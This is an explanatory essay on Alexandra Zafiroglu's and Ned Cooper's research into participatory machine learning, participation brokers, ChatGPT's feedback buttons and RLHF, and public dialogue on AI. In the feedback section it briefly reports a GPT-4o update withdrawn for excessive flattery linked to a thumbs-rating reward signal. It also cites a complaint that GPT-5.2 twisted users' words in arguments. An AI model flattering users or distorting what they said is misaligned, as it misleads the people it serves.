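Zafiroglu and Chang are more convincing about ethnographers' duty than about their career prospects. They call their approach "unapologetically ethnography-centric", and they don't explain why a company would promote employees for raising awkward objections. They also don't say what ethnographers should do if the company overrules them, such as resign or go public. That choice may be hard to recognise from inside the company, because an employee who wins small concessions can also make a harmful product look respectable.

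They expected universities to prepare ethnographers for this work by teaching them how machines create digital records and what those records cannot show. They cited the 3A Institute, which Zafiroglu joined the following year, as an example of such training already under way.

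## What has she argued at the ANU about who shapes AI?

At Intel, Zafiroglu wanted companies to treat the people who live with smart machines as experts on those machines. At the ANU, she and her colleagues studied how much say those people have while developers are still building and adjusting the machines. *Alexandra Zafiroglu* lists three papers from 2022 to 2024, and she is the second author of each. Ned Cooper, whose doctorate she supervised, led the two on machine learning.

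### Three cybernetic lenses

In *Cybernetic Lenses for Designing and Living in a Complex World* (2022), Andres, Zafiroglu and colleagues planned a half-day workshop for OzCHI, an Australian conference on how people use computers. The ten authors, six of whom worked at the School of Cybernetics, thought designers and engineers often didn't know how to use cybernetics. They wanted to teach 15 to 25 participants three "lenses", or ways of looking at a technology.

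In the "observed systems" lens, a designer looks at a machine from outside, decides what belongs to the system and gives it a goal. One example is a three-wheeled robot tortoise that keeps measuring the light around it and turning towards the source. The "observing systems" lens includes the person in the system. For example, a rider and an electric bike work together if the bike uses traffic-light data to adjust its motor so that they reach the lights on green. The "mutually observing systems" lens includes wider social effects, such as what happens to a funeral when people take part through a remote-controlled robot.

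The paper is a plan, so it offers no evidence that the lenses lead to better designs. But it highlights that somebody has to decide where a system ends. The designers of a diagnostic tool might count the doctor who uses it as part of the system but leave out the patient, and they would then be less likely to hear the patient's complaints.

### The people in the middle

Participatory machine learning involves users and affected people in designing and developing machine learning systems. It builds on a movement that began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in how employers introduced computers at work. Critics worry about "participation-washing", in which developers consult people for show but make the real decisions themselves.

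Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, studied the people who run such projects. They called them participation brokers because these people decide who takes part and then turn the contributions into something developers can use. Between November 2022 and mid-2023, they held hour-long interviews with 18 brokers. Ten worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Half of the interviews were about projects in the United States, although the researchers had tried to find projects elsewhere.

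Most brokers chose a system's intended users as participants and relied heavily on organisations they already knew to find them. They found it harder to involve people who would be affected by a system but never use it. One broker said that "innovation is not a consensus-building process" and that developers were nowhere near letting patients help create medical algorithms. That broker hoped only for more transparency.

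Later research also found that relationships matter in recruitment. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects and interviewed five AI researchers. Recruitment results depended on the researchers' goals, working conditions and relationships with participants. Kim and colleagues recommended recruiting with those relationships in mind and recording how it went.

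A drawback of the advice is that people who belong to no organisation and know no researchers are the easiest to miss. A good record would at least let readers see who was absent.

### When people's knowledge has to become data

The main conflict Cooper and Zafiroglu describe is between the messy things people know about their own situation and the tidy data a model needs. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. A patient may explain that the last bus leaves before afternoon appointments end, but the training data may include only "attended" or "missed". A model trained on that data could rate her as unreliable when she only needs a morning appointment.

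The brokers faced versions of this problem throughout their projects. Some began by showing people a working model because few could imagine uses for machine learning in the abstract. But a demonstration can rule out the option of not using machine learning at all.

Brokers then had to teach participants what kind of data a model needs. One explained that participants had to record objects in different places and kinds of light, because otherwise "the data is rubbish" and so is the AI.

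Labelling the data caused frustration. Participants wanted to talk about their problems, but the conversation kept narrowing to the format the model required. They could help sort examples into categories, but brokers had the power to decide what the categories were.

Building the model was the hardest stage to involve participants in. Some brokers thought this mattered little, because the labelled data already determined much of the result and they could quickly change a model after people had tried it. They preferred to involve people in evaluation. In medicine, some wanted the general practitioners who would use a tool to test it, instead of the specialists who had labelled its data. In some projects in the Global South, local experts could decide whether a model was good enough to use, which gave them real power over developers based elsewhere.

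The data scientists also complained that working with participants upset their usual routine and left less time for the technical questions they enjoyed. Brokers said the research community gave them little credit for the number or variety of people they had involved.

### Should brokers take sides?

Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to do more than fit people into a process that engineers have already designed. Brokers should teach users enough about machine learning to question it, learn from users about the place where it will operate, and argue for users' interests with developers. Brokers should also treat frustration and refusal as useful feedback. The clinic's broker, for example, could tell the developers that patients hate the booking system, even though the dataset doesn't record this.

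The interviews only partly support this advice. They show that brokers have a lot of power and that some already teach and campaign. But the researchers did not interview any participants, so the interviews cannot show that participants want a broker to speak for them. A broker who chooses the participants and then becomes their advocate also gains even more influence.

The sample also favours people who already believe in participation, because the researchers began with presenters from a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning and asked them to recommend others. They contacted 34 people, but many in industry and government were too busy or worried about anonymity. Advocacy is probably hardest in those settings. A company can ignore or replace a broker who takes the users' side. Zafiroglu's 2018 call for accountability had also left this problem unsolved.

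### How a click can change a chatbot

Cooper next led a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, such as the buttons for rating answers, again with Zafiroglu as second author. They surveyed 526 users in May 2023, posted the paper in 2024 and revised it in October 2025.

The buttons matter because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Typically, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A thumbs-up can serve as a judgement of one answer. If a user asks for another answer and says it is better, the company also gets a comparison.

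OpenAI has confirmed using ratings in training. In May 2025, it said an update to GPT-4o had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had withdrawn the update because the model had become too flattering, and it thought the new signal had probably contributed to the flattery.

To analyse the buttons, the two researchers used a framework developed by the sociologist Jenny Davis, which describes six ways a design can steer the people who use it. The effect also depends on whether people notice a feature, whether they are able to use it and whether they feel it is meant for people like them. The researchers found an example of each mechanism in ChatGPT:

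- OpenAI requested feedback on whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, which are standards that AI developers had chosen.
- It demanded that people use ChatGPT before they could rate it. A teacher who never used it but had to mark essays her pupils wrote with it had no button to press.
- It encouraged quick ratings. Of the users surveyed, 76.0% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 29.0% had written a comment.
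- It discouraged group feedback, because each user rated answers alone and had nowhere in the interface to discuss them with others.
- It refused to let users change their feedback later, even if they found out that a convincing answer was wrong.
- It allowed people to give their views elsewhere. About a fifth had done so, most often on Twitter, now called X.

The difference between ratings and comments is partly due to the design. Users could comment only after clicking a thumb, and 38.0% of those who clicked one also wrote something. Typing takes longer than clicking, so many people would probably skip it in any interface.

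The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to help develop AI or improve its performance. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the motives listed in the survey. Only 11.2% recalled any follow-up from OpenAI, although 15 of those 17 were satisfied with it. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing, and many apparently didn't know what had become of their comments.

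The researchers thought the design had led users to see feedback mainly as a way to improve performance. This is plausible, but a survey about one interface can't establish it. People who use a chatbot to check facts or write emails may simply care most about whether it does those tasks well.

### Early users and their memories

The survey's respondents were not representative of ChatGPT's users, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited people through their own networks and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Among those who gave their details, 63% were men and 77% were under 35. Fewer than 2% lived in Asia. About a fifth worked or had worked in AI or a related field.

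They were also early adopters. In surveys that spring, only about 15% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. Early users of a new technology are probably keener than later users to help improve it, and more interested in its technical faults.

Respondents also had to describe their behaviour from memory. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback. That figure covers typed feedback, not clicks, so it does not directly contradict the survey, but it gives reason to suspect that the respondents were unusually keen or overestimated how often they gave ratings.

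These weaknesses make the percentages unreliable as estimates for all users, but they matter less for the criticism of the interface, because anyone could see from the screen that users rated answers alone and that people who didn't use ChatGPT had no button for rating them.

A more serious limit is that OpenAI keeps changing the feedback screen. By May 2024, it had replaced the empty comment box after a thumbs-down with a set of categories. It also sometimes showed users two answers and asked which was better. Both changes made feedback easier to process, but they further restricted in advance what users could tell the company.

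The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were still there after OpenAI introduced its deep research feature in 2025. *User Feedback for OpenAI*, a post about the feature on the company's forum, complains that the buttons gave no clear sign that a click had registered. In *ChatGPT Feedback for Improvement*, Yang Jiwen objected at length on the same forum that a later model, GPT-5.2, argued with users by twisting what they had told it, a complaint that a thumbs-down could not have explained.

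Users can discuss issues on the forum, but neither post shows whether a complaint there changes the model. The six findings describe the interface of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI may have changed the buttons again by late 2026, so some findings may no longer apply.

### Can a better interface help?

Sharma and colleagues tried to improve the feedback people give chatbots. They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which concerned common ground with the chatbot, checking its answers, communicating with it and giving it enough information. The feedback people typed in real conversations was often as vague as "wrong", which doesn't specify what the chatbot should fix.

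They then built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids for overcoming these barriers. Twenty people did one set of tasks with both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT's ordinary interface, and gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. Because the same people used both interfaces, this study is better evidence than the 2023 survey that an interface affects what people contribute.

However, Sharma and colleagues wanted feedback that would help a chatbot complete a user's task and might later help developers train it. A well-designed comment box would let a user explain exactly what was wrong with an essay plan, but it wouldn't give them a say in whether schools should use the chatbot.

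### From preferences to public dialogue

Cooper and his supervisor considered this larger question the important one. They concluded that companies should shift from fitting a model's answers to users' preferences to holding a lasting dialogue with the public about what these systems are for. Alignment researchers often ask how to make a model behave as people want. Cooper and his supervisor also wanted to know which people, and whether anyone had asked them about the model's purpose.

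They called for "infrastructuring", a term from participatory design for building and maintaining the relationships, tools and institutions that let people keep taking part. They suggested workshops with people in education, health care and journalism, and wanted companies to listen to groups and institutions as well as individual users. A teachers' union, for example, might object to any use of a chatbot in marking, and its members could not express that objection by rating the chatbot's marks.

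The researchers also criticised the AI companies' experiments with public input. OpenAI had funded projects on "democratic inputs" to AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on rules drawn from the results.

The researchers accepted that such experiments go further than the buttons, because they can include people who don't use the product and let participants consider one another's views. However, participants commented on how a model should answer but had no say in earlier decisions about what to build. Most of the experiments were also based on the assumption that agreement was desirable and possible. Communities may want incompatible things, and a company selling a product has an incentive to announce that everyone agrees.

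Still, there is a good case for the experiments. A chatbot's answers are a large part of its effect on people, and a company can change them much faster than it can decide what AI is for. Anthropic also trained a model on its participants' rules, so they could identify a result of their input, which people who click a thumbs-down usually can't do.

A company also can't avoid the disagreements by leaving them open, because a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion. Rules that many members of the public support seem a better basis for that response than the preferences of the company's staff. Different versions for different communities would settle some disputes, but not those over what every version should refuse to do.

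A bigger weakness of the call for dialogue is that it gives companies little reason to act on what they hear. If teachers spent a year telling a company to keep its chatbot out of marking, the company could still sell it to schools for that purpose, and the teachers would have no more power than before. Regulators, courts or large customers could force the company to act on the teachers' objections, but the researchers focus mostly on how to hold the dialogue.

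In his doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*, Cooper (2025) puts more emphasis on conflict. He argues that participation tends to turn from a relationship into a procedure as systems grow, and that adding people to the existing channels could entrench the companies' advantage. For community projects, he wants funders and publishers to value work with participants as highly as technical work.

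For large language models, Cooper proposes "productive contestation", in which groups with a shared concern challenge how companies develop the models and where people use them, as well as the models' answers. Zafiroglu supervised the thesis, but the proposal is his own. It is a more realistic answer to the problem of power than dialogue alone, because an organised group can refuse to use a product or persuade others not to buy it.
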